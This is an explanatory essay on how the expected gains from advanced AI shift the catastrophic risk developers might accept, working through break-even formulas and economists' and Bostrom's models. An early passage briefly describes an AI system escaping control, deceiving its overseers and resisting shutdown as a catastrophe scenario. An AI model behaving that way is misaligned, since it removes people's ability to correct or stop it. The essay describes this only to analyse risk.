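# How the size of the expected prize shifts developers' acceptable level of catastrophic risk

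## Acceptable risk, the prize and the break-even point

In decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker still thinks it better to go ahead than not. The decision-maker may be a company, a government or, in much of the economics literature, an imaginary planner who acts for everybody. The possible gains are very large. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). It is disputed whether larger gains should raise the risk that developers accept. A larger gain seems to justify a larger risk, but gains from technology also tend to make people richer along the way, which gives them more to lose.

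### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers who talk about catastrophe from AI usually mean either that people could use a powerful system to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or that the system itself could escape human control, deceiving its overseers and resisting shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes both. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), defines catastrophe more narrowly as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In Gan's account, the danger grows with capability because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend and better able to escape their control.

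Company documents often set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any foreseeable single incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework itself warns that the company's older safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A 5% chance of 50 deaths and a 5% chance of human extinction are very different risks, so a percentage means little unless the outcome is specified. Here "catastrophe" means extinction or an irreversible loss of control.

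Some estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are high by the standards of any other industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Axios reports a figure above 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%, and Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are personal judgments about an unprecedented event, and nobody has a track record to show how accurate they are.

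The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the percentage. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk each company may run, for example at 1% a month. Gan shows that a risk of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. By the same arithmetic, the chance reaches about 30% in three years. In the AI Futures Project's worked example of development at full speed, the total risk is 75% over 18 months.

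### Why a developer that continues accepts some risk

No leading developer thinks it can eliminate the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that people can never reduce risks "to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. OpenAI would like every major training run to rest on a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. The company treats this as an aspiration for now, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In a September 2026 statement reproduced in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet two months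 later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A developer that keeps building while these problems are unsolved accepts the remaining risk, even if it never names a figure.

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and keeps building does not necessarily accept a risk that high. Hubinger's figure covers everything that all developers do, whereas Anthropic decides only about its own marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other developers already cause. Amodei's case for founding the company was that it could reduce the total risk.

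Amodei also objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully people build. This is a fair point, and it means developers partly choose the probability of catastrophe, but they still need a cutoff to decide how much care is enough. People also disagree about how quickly care reduces the risk. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei and Lifland could therefore disagree about whether to pause even if they accepted the same level of risk.

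### The now-or-never cutoff

In the simplest case, the only options are to build advanced AI now or never, and two quantities determine how much risk is acceptable. The prize is what a decision-maker expects to gain if someone builds it and it goes well, such as income, longer life, profit or power. The baseline is what the decision-maker has and can expect without taking the gamble now.

Let B stand for the value of the baseline and S for the value of success, which counts everything the decision-maker has in the good outcome, so that the prize is S minus B. Give catastrophe a value of zero, and let p be its probability. Going ahead yields S with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. It beats the baseline when

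(1 − p) × S > B

Dividing both sides by S and rearranging gives p < 1 − B/S. The break-even point, at which the two options are equally good, is therefore

cutoff = 1 − B/S

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, concludes that a planner who maximises the population's expected welfare should use AI if the one-time risk of extinction is below one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same rule to years of life. He calculates that if people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 with it, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below 97%. The two authors reach very different cutoffs in many of their cases because they assume different values for the welfare or years of life that people would have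 with and without AI.

Some neutral numbers show how the cutoff moves.

| Baseline (B) | Success (S) | Prize (S − B) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 90 | 140 | 50 | 36% |
| 90 | 180 | 90 | 50% |

A larger prize raises the acceptable risk of catastrophe, and a better baseline lowers it. If the baseline is worth 50, success 100 and catastrophe 0, the decision-maker breaks even at a 50% risk. Making success ten times as valuable raises the break-even risk to 95%. If success is still worth 100 but the baseline is worth 90, the break-even risk falls to 10%, because a decision-maker who already has nine tenths of what success would bring has little reason to gamble it.

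The last two rows show that the cutoff depends only on the ratio of success to baseline. In the fourth row the prize is 50, as in the first, but the cutoff is lower because the same gain has to justify putting 90 at risk. In the fifth row baseline and success are both 80% higher than in the first, and the cutoff is back at 50%. To work out how a doubling of the gains from AI changes acceptable risk, one therefore also has to know what happened to the baseline.

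The formula depends on several assumptions. B and S measure well-being, which need not rise in proportion to money. A tenfold increase in income may raise a person's well-being by much less than ten times, and in some standard economic models well-being has a ceiling. The formula also gives catastrophe a value of zero. If the bad outcome has some other value D, the cutoff becomes (S − B)/(S − D). In the first row, a milder disaster that leaves people with a well-being of 25 would raise the cutoff from 50% to 67%, while an outcome much worse than death, at −100, would lower it to 25%. Finally, the formula assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh a chance of catastrophe, which defenders of an absolute limit deny.

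The baseline is also dangerous. Bostrom points out that some 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. Developers make a similar point about rivals. In Amodei's view, declining to build either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anyone who believes this has a lower baseline, and so a higher cutoff, even if success is worth no more than before. With success at 100, lowering the baseline from 50 to 20 raises the cutoff from 50% to 80%. Beliefs about what happens if one holds back can therefore affect the cutoff as much as beliefs about how good success would be.

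### The assumption of a fixed tolerance

People reasoning informally about AI safety often overlook this and assume that a developer keeps its acceptable risk constant and turns any gain in safety into speed. Suppose a company tolerates a 10% risk of catastrophe and is running at that limit. Outside researchers then find a method that would halve the risk at the company's current pace. If the assumption holds, the company speeds up until the risk is back at 10%, so the researchers' work makes AI development faster but no safer.

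The worry has theoretical support. In the simplest version of the model in Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, which assumes that a laboratory considers life without AI no better than the catastrophe, additional safety work does not change the odds of survival. In a cruder version of the idea, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that when outsiders do safety work a company would have paid for anyway, they free up money that the company probably uses mostly "to race faster". According to *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, none of this requires competition, though competition often makes it worse.

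The assumption holds only if the developer is already holding back out of caution. A company moving as fast as its chips and staff allow can't respond to safety work by speeding up, so the work makes things safer. One commenter on Trammell's post thought this was true of the industry at the time. Trammell largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change once systems offer enormous benefits at large risk.

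The result would change again if the company's cutoff for acceptable risk moved. If a larger prize raised the cutoff from 10% to 15% as the new method arrived, the world could end up in more danger than before the discovery. If a better baseline lowered the cutoff to 6%, most of the safety gain would remain. Under this kind of reasoning, estimating how much safety work helps requires some view of how the cutoff will change.

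### What people mean by growing stakes

People who say that the stakes in AI are growing may mean that the gains are larger, that the world is richer, or that more is lost by delay.

Larger gains are the most familiar reason for the cutoff to rise. Upcoming systems could do more than earlier ones, so S rises, and the cutoff rises with it if nothing else changes. OpenAI names commercial, national and human reasons for building, and writes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. S is different for a company, a state and a patient with cancer, and may grow at a different rate for each.

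A richer world has the opposite effect. OpenAI also credits existing AI with helping to find treatments, speeding up science and enabling new businesses. The benefits that people can keep without building anything more dangerous belong to the baseline. Success with AI so far is therefore a reason to be more careful with the next step, unless it raises the value of succeeding at that step by at least the same proportion as it raises the baseline.

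The now-or-never formula leaves out what a decision-maker loses by waiting another year, including the chance of losing the prize for good. Jones acknowledges this gap, noting that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk and to apply the cutoff only once no further reduction is possible. When waiting is an option, going ahead today has to be better than going ahead later, which is a harder test than beating the baseline.

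The second row of the table has a cutoff of 95%. If the risk is 20% today and would be 15% after a year of safety work, building now is worth 80% of 1,000, or 800, and building next year is worth 850, minus any value lost by waiting. A developer who would accept a 95% risk in a now-or-never choice should still refuse 20% today if waiting loses less than 50. But if a rival has a one-in-ten chance of permanently taking the prize during that year, leaving the developer with only the baseline of 50, waiting is worth at most 770, so building now is better. The rival makes delay worse without changing the prize or the baseline. This threat is relevant to current proposals, since Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted.

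The main positions differ over which of these changes dominates. Some economists hold that richer societies should accept less risk because well-being has an upper limit, while Bostrom and others hold that much longer lives can justify a great deal of risk. Others stress that a large prize is worth waiting for if it will still be available later. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) examines competing firms that may race even when reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines the point at which a state's fear of catastrophe outweighs its expected payoff from racing. Among those who want someone other than the developers to set the limit, some favor a fixed threshold regardless of the benefits, and others favor one that takes the benefits into account.

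## The case that richer societies should accept less risk

B and S in the now-or-never formula measure well-being, not money. If extra consumption loses value fast enough as people get richer, even an enormous economic prize adds little to their well-being, while those who gamble for it risk everything they already have. The Stanford economist Jones develops this argument in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

### From consumption to well-being

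Jones uses the standard economic utility function. In a year in which a person consumes c, their well-being is

u(c) = M + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death counts as zero, and c = 1 stands for average consumption in the United States today. The curvature, γ, says how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. The constant M sets how good life is compared with death. (If γ is exactly 1 the fraction has a zero underneath, so economists use M + log c instead and speak of log utility.)

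With γ above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. At γ = 2 it is −1/c, which is −1 at today's consumption, −0.1 at ten times that level and −0.001 at a thousand times. Well-being therefore rises towards M but never exceeds it, and economists call such a function bounded. Log utility grows very slowly but has no ceiling, so enough consumption can raise it to any level.

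To find M, Jones starts from the value of a year of life. Typical US estimates put the remaining life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of some 40 years to come. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. In the model this value is

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. With γ = 2 this comes to M × c − 1, and since it has to equal 6 at today's consumption, M is 7. The average American therefore already has a well-being of 6 out of a possible 7, and limitless wealth could add only a sixth to it.

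The value of a year of life also rises as people get richer. When consumption is twice today's level, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption if γ is 2, but only 6.7 years with log utility.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year it has a chance δ of causing extinction. A planner decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. One more year of AI raises consumption in all later years by the fraction g. It also brings a chance δ of losing those later years, each of which is worth v(c) years' consumption. The extra year pays as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the planner should run the AI until

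v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate make no difference here, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, a ratio of 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6, and the planner runs the AI until that value reaches 10.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
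| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that the planner stops only after consumption has grown 55-fold, and accepts a 1-in-3 chance of ending humanity to get there. With γ = 2, the planner stops after consumption has grown 57% and accepts a risk of about 4%.

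If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so no planner would run the AI, whatever the curvature of utility. Jones made up both the 1% and the 2% for illustration. With 10% growth, the cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the danger precisely enough to say which side of it AI is on. Some of the risks under discussion are well above the cutoff, though. At the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month, AI would have to bring growth of around 70% a year before consumption alone could justify running it.

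The same rule gives a first estimate of how a larger prize affects acceptable risk. If AI brings growth of 30% a year instead of 10%, at the same yearly risk of 1%, the planner with log utility accepts a total risk of 55% instead of 33%. The planner with γ = 2 accepts 4.8% instead of 4.4%. This second planner's consumption rises to more than four times today's level instead of 1.57 times, but it gets there in about the same number of years, and the planner then has little reason to accept more risk.

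### The cutoff for a one-time gamble

In Jones's second model, people make a now-or-never choice about adopting AI and face a single extinction risk when they adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With it, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones uses as the extreme case of a technological singularity. If AI does not lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risks are as follows.

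| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The cutoff rises from left to right in every row, so a larger prize still justifies a larger risk even with a ceiling on well-being, though not a much larger one. For a planner with γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies only about two percentage points more risk than 10% growth. People sometimes summarize Jones's result as "bigger gains should make us more cautious", which is incorrect.

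When γ is 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival would be enough to justify the risk. Jones finds this unappealing, and macroeconomists mostly use values above 1. Jones's cutoffs are far higher when AI also lengthens lives, because the ceiling on the utility of consumption does not limit the value of extra years.

### Starting richer

We can see how far a better baseline lowers acceptable risk by comparing the risk people would accept for infinite consumption from different starting points, assuming γ = 2, the ceiling of 7, and no growth over time.

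| Consumption before the gamble | Well-being | Most that success can add | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Twice today's | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7.1% |
| Ten times today's | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1.4% |

Someone ten times as rich as today's average American is so close to the limit of how much wealth can improve their life that they should accept at most a 1.4% chance of death in exchange for limitless wealth. At 10% growth, consumption doubles in about seven years. If earlier and safer AI systems produced that doubling, the acceptable risk of the next step in AI development would halve, however large the economic gain from it.

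The 7.1% in the middle row is also Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption in the one-time gamble. In that model people expect to grow richer without AI, and at Jones's discount rate, steady growth of 2% a year is worth exactly as much as doubling consumption today, so expected wealth counts towards the baseline just as present wealth does. An extension of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, gets a similar result for an AI that people can switch off. With γ close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 if the economy can grow at 2% without it.

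The argument does depend on γ being at least 1. Suppose the prize is a tenfold rise in consumption, and keep a year of life worth six years' consumption today. The cutoffs are then:

| Curvature (γ) | Starting from today's consumption | Starting ten times richer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 57% |
| 1 (log utility) | 28% | 22% |
| 2 | 13% | 1.3% |

With γ = 0.5, richer people should accept more risk, because a tenfold rise is worth more the richer they are. With log utility (γ = 1), they should accept slightly less. The cutoff falls sharply only at higher values of γ.

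Jones points out that poor people should therefore accept more risk than rich people. At half of average US consumption and γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption. A planner for people at that level would accept a total extinction risk of about 10%, and would run the AI even at the 2% yearly risk that Americans should refuse, so no single cutoff would suit everyone who shares the danger.

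### Safety as something the rich buy

The idea predates the debate about AI. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used it to explain why rich countries spend a growing share of their income on health. A third car adds little to a person's well-being, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of it, so people shift their spending from goods to health as they get richer. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied the same reasoning to technologies that can kill, and argued that a rich society may want to slow its growth or redirect research towards saving lives. In one version of his model, each new technology carries a risk of death, as in Russian roulette, and a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops developing new ones.

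Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in a 2020 draft. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy it but not yet enough wealth to make people willing to spend much on safety. Philip Trammell, who also wrote *Notes on risk compensation*, later joined him as co-author. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology at level A allows consumption of up to A. Society consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

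risk = constant × A^α × x^β

with β greater than α, and both positive. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if people go on consuming the same fraction of what they could. But a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety becomes safer.

At first people are poor and the best policy is to consume everything, so the risk rises with technology. Later an extra unit of consumption matters less, and the future is worth more, so the planner starts giving up consumption and the risk falls. Its long-run rate of decline is

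(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × growth rate of technology

The probability of long-term survival is positive only when γ is above 1, the same property of the utility function that keeps Jones's planner cautious. With log utility (γ = 1), the risk still falls, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and with γ below 1 it settles at a constant level.

In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and technology grows at 2% a year. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and then falls, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The 65% is not a forecast, because they chose some of these inputs to make the curve easy to see, and 0.1% a year is far below what many AI researchers fear.

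More surprisingly, they conclude that a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time in the dangerous period and reach the rich, careful one sooner. The wealth argument can therefore support faster growth in general, even though it counts against particular gambles.

How far this carries over to AI depends on where the danger comes from. Moving quickly through the risky stage helps if the danger comes from having a technology, but going faster leaves the total risk unchanged if the danger comes from developing it, as in Jones's models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that small changes to those models can make going faster either raise or lower the total risk. Their result also depends on someone being able to make society pay for safety once it is rich enough to want to, and they warn that bad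 enough policy could overturn it. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they object to models in which stagnation carries no risk. They argue that if some dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find much lower cutoffs than Jones. Their planner weighs AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year against an immediate risk of extinction. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with γ = 2. Once again, a larger prize raises the cutoff only slightly. At γ = 1.5, it rises from 0.11% if AI brings 5% growth to 0.30% if AI brings 40%.

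Jones's planner would accept a 4.9% risk at γ = 2 in return for much slower growth, so the ceiling alone can't explain why these figures are so small. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at subsistence consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At γ = 1.5, this already puts people within half a percent of the ceiling on well-being, so AI can add almost nothing to it. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, compared with the $250,000 Jones takes from US estimates.

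If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, and the rest of their calculation stays the same, the cutoff at γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their claim that a realistic planner would refuse nearly all risk therefore depends on a very high implied value of life, which they do not defend. The direction of their result is sound, but Jones's numbers have better support.

Their doubt that a planner will make the choice is better founded. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and think that these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. That would be strange if such people cared only about their own consumption. With γ = 2 and Jones's ceiling, a founder who consumes a thousand times the US average should refuse any risk of death above about 1 in 7,000, even for limitless wealth. Founders who go ahead at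 much higher risk must want something other than consumption or believe that the danger will come whether or not they build.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A planner who would accept a large risk may still give up a great deal to reduce it. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the planner with log utility would go ahead at a 45% risk of extinction, but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk. These choices are consistent because the more valuable the future that AI could bring, the stronger the case for both accepting a larger risk when there is no alternative and giving up more consumption to reduce the risk when there is one.

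In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much safety is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US output per head. Jones then has to guess how much safety spending would reduce the risk. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a death rate of about 0.3%.

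The weak point is that nobody knows how much a dollar of safety research would reduce the risk. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about this, the size of the risk and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best share is 15.8% if a life is worth $10 million and 8.3% if it is worth $5 million. If a life is worth $15 million, as it might be in a richer society, the share rises to 20.2%. So wealth should make people spend more on safety as well as refuse more gambles.

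### Could AI raise the ceiling?

The ceiling in these models represents the best life that money can buy, which changes over time. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics or a flight across an ocean. The Effective Altruism Forum extension of Jones's model credits Trammell with the point that new products may raise the ceiling, in which case a utility function fitted to today's choices understates what technology can add.

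With γ = 2, an average American has a utility of 6 against a ceiling of 7, and should accept at most a 14.3% risk for infinite consumption. If AI also raised the ceiling to 10, the cutoff would be 40%. Nobody has a good way to estimate how far AI could raise it. Economists infer the curvature of utility from choices over existing goods, which provide little evidence about goods that nobody has invented. Bounded utility is a strong argument against taking large risks for more of the goods that exist now, but a much weaker one when the prize would change what a good life can contain.

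### Death, people not yet born and extinction

Death can be given a value of zero because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The cutoff depends on how far above death people place their present lives. In the simple example without growth, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v), where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 14.3% at Jones's value of 6, 20% at the value of 4 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present day, and 9% at a value of 10. Reasonable disagreement about the value of life moves the cutoff by several percentage points without changing the argument.

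The ceiling applies to each person's well-being, but total well-being has no ceiling if AI allows many more people to exist. In the forum extension, any population growth that AI brings is subtracted from the yearly risk. If AI raises the population by 1% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the two cancel, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being never switches AI off. The result depends heavily on how the planner counts additional people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) considers a case where AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff is 52% if every additional person counts in full, and 8% if additional people count for less and less. These are rough figures from a blog post, and they depend on how one scales the starting population, but they show that a ceiling on individual well-being restrains only some planners.

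The acceptable risk also depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, Growiec and Prettner's planner with γ = 1.5 would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because everything after that date carries only 0.28% of the total weight. Few people would endorse this on reflection. A lower discount rate gives later generations more weight, which can raise or lower the acceptable risk depending on whether utility has a ceiling. When Growiec and Prettner cut the rate from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 45% to 88% with log utility, which has no ceiling. With γ = 1.5 there is a ceiling, and the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% because ordinary growth would bring later generations close to it anyway.

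Finally, Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Each individual faces the same 10% chance of dying either way, so a planner who only adds up individual prospects rates the two equally. Most people don't, because humanity can't recover if everybody dies. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason to expect this: survivors can make up for scattered deaths by having children, which is impossible if everyone dies at once. The $10 million value of a life comes from individual risks, so it leaves out this difference. If extinction is twice as bad as the loss of all present lives, the 14.3% cutoff in the simple example falls to 7.7%.

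## The case that longer lives justify a high risk

If AI could cure cancer or slow ageing, people would gain extra years of life, and the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of those years. At γ = 2, limitless wealth could raise the average American's total well-being by at most a sixth, while doubling that person's lifespan would double it. A planner who would refuse almost any catastrophic risk in exchange for wealth may therefore accept a large one in exchange for longer life.

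### Trading one cause of death for another

Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units". Suppose an AI adds half a percentage point to everyone's yearly chance of dying because it might destroy humanity, while its medical discoveries cut their yearly chance of dying from illness by half a point. Each person's chance of surviving the year does not change, regardless of how much they value money.

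Jones returns to the one-time gamble and assumes AI halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoffs below compare this gain with a rise in annual growth from 2% to 10%. Jones reports the cutoffs for faster growth alone and for both gains together, and the cutoffs for lower mortality alone follow from the same formula.

| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Halved mortality only | Both |
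|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

The medical gains raise the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Halving mortality justifies a risk of at least 25% even if incomes grow no faster, and the curvature of utility hardly affects this result.

The 25% cutoff comes from how quickly the value of future well-being shrinks. Jones's planner discounts later years by 1% a year (after allowing for births), and deaths take away another 1%, so the value shrinks by 2% a year. At that rate, all future well-being is worth 50 times the first year's amount. Halving mortality slows the decline to 1.5% a year and raises the total to about 67 times that amount. The baseline is three quarters of this higher total, so the planner would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 25%.

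### A planner who gives the future more weight

When well-being has a ceiling, a planner who gives the future more weight accepts less risk, but longer lives can reverse this. Jones shows this reversal for an AI that makes consumption infinite. If the AI does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

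In this version, value shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% with it, because mortality falls by half a percentage point. The same yearly well-being is therefore worth eleven times as much over the whole future, so a planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

But much of this gain goes to people who do not exist yet. One way to get Jones's rates is to assume no discounting, births equal to 0.45% of the population each year, and deaths equal to 1%. The population then shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, so far more people get to live. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed and AI doubles how long each person lives. The cutoff is then 50%, which is still very high, but the drop from 91% suggests that the higher figure depends heavily on the size of the future population.

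### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom asks what the gamble is worth to people alive today. This person-affecting standpoint considers only the interests of existing people, while the impersonal standpoint also considers everyone who might live later. Bostrom had already discussed whether to speed up or slow down work on superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he called it crucial to give such a system human-friendly motivations.

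The patient in Bostrom's 2026 surgery analogy has advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly grows. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that without superintelligence, age and disease will likewise kill nearly everyone now alive within decades.

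Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person can expect about 40 more years, because global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom bases his estimate for a successful launch on healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, who have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level permanently, they would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk of catastrophe is one minus the ratio of 40 to 1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

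The exact length of the longer life matters little once it runs to centuries. A remaining lifespan of 400 years already gives a cutoff of 90%.

Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If q₀ is the quality of a year without superintelligence and q₁ the quality of a year with it, the cutoff becomes

1 − (q₀ × 40) / (q₁ × 1,400)

Making life twice as good barely changes the 97% cutoff, but it doubles the cutoff for the 60-year case from 33% to 67%. Money alone would not improve life that much at γ = 2, where even limitless wealth would raise the 60-year cutoff only to 43%. Any further improvement would have to come from things that people can't buy today, such as a cure for dementia.

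### When distant years count for less

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He therefore also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before. Studies in health economics suggest a curvature, which measures how quickly this value declines, of about 0.26 for years of life, compared with the 1 to 3 that economists commonly use for consumption. At 0.26, doubling a person's remaining lifespan makes it worth 67% more, so they should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death for it.

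Some people also care less about a benefit simply because it is far off, and Bostrom's middle estimate for this is a discount rate of 3% a year. He uses both adjustments in models of when to launch. Applied to the now-or-never choice, with a constant yearly chance of death, they give these cutoffs:

| How people value later years | 60 years with AI | 1,400 years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 33% | 97% |
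| Curvature of 0.26 | 26% | 93% |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 44% |
| Both | 11% | 35% |

The discount rate makes by far the larger difference. At 3% a year, an endless life is worth only about 33 years at full value, and the 40 years people can already expect are worth 18. Discounting therefore caps the value of longer life, much as high curvature caps the value of wealth. At this rate, no increase in lifespan alone could justify a risk above 45%. A 97% risk is justified only if people care as much about a year of life in the 31st century as about next year.

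On a more sceptical view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that age adds little. A 1,400-year life would then lose most of its value, and what remained would come mainly from the better quality of life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Old people evidently want to go on living even in poor health, but the study is weak evidence of how much they would value living past 1,000.

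### Priority to the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours taking the gamble sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

Suppose one person has 10 years left and another has 60, and success would give each of them 100. Counting their years equally gives a cutoff of 65%. If the first person's years count double, the cutoff rises to 73%.

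This calculation measures how well off people are by their prospects before the gamble. A ten-year-old who dies in the catastrophe has a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who dies of heart disease, so anyone who gives priority to the people whose lives actually turn out worst has a reason to be more cautious.

### Would AI deliver the extra years?

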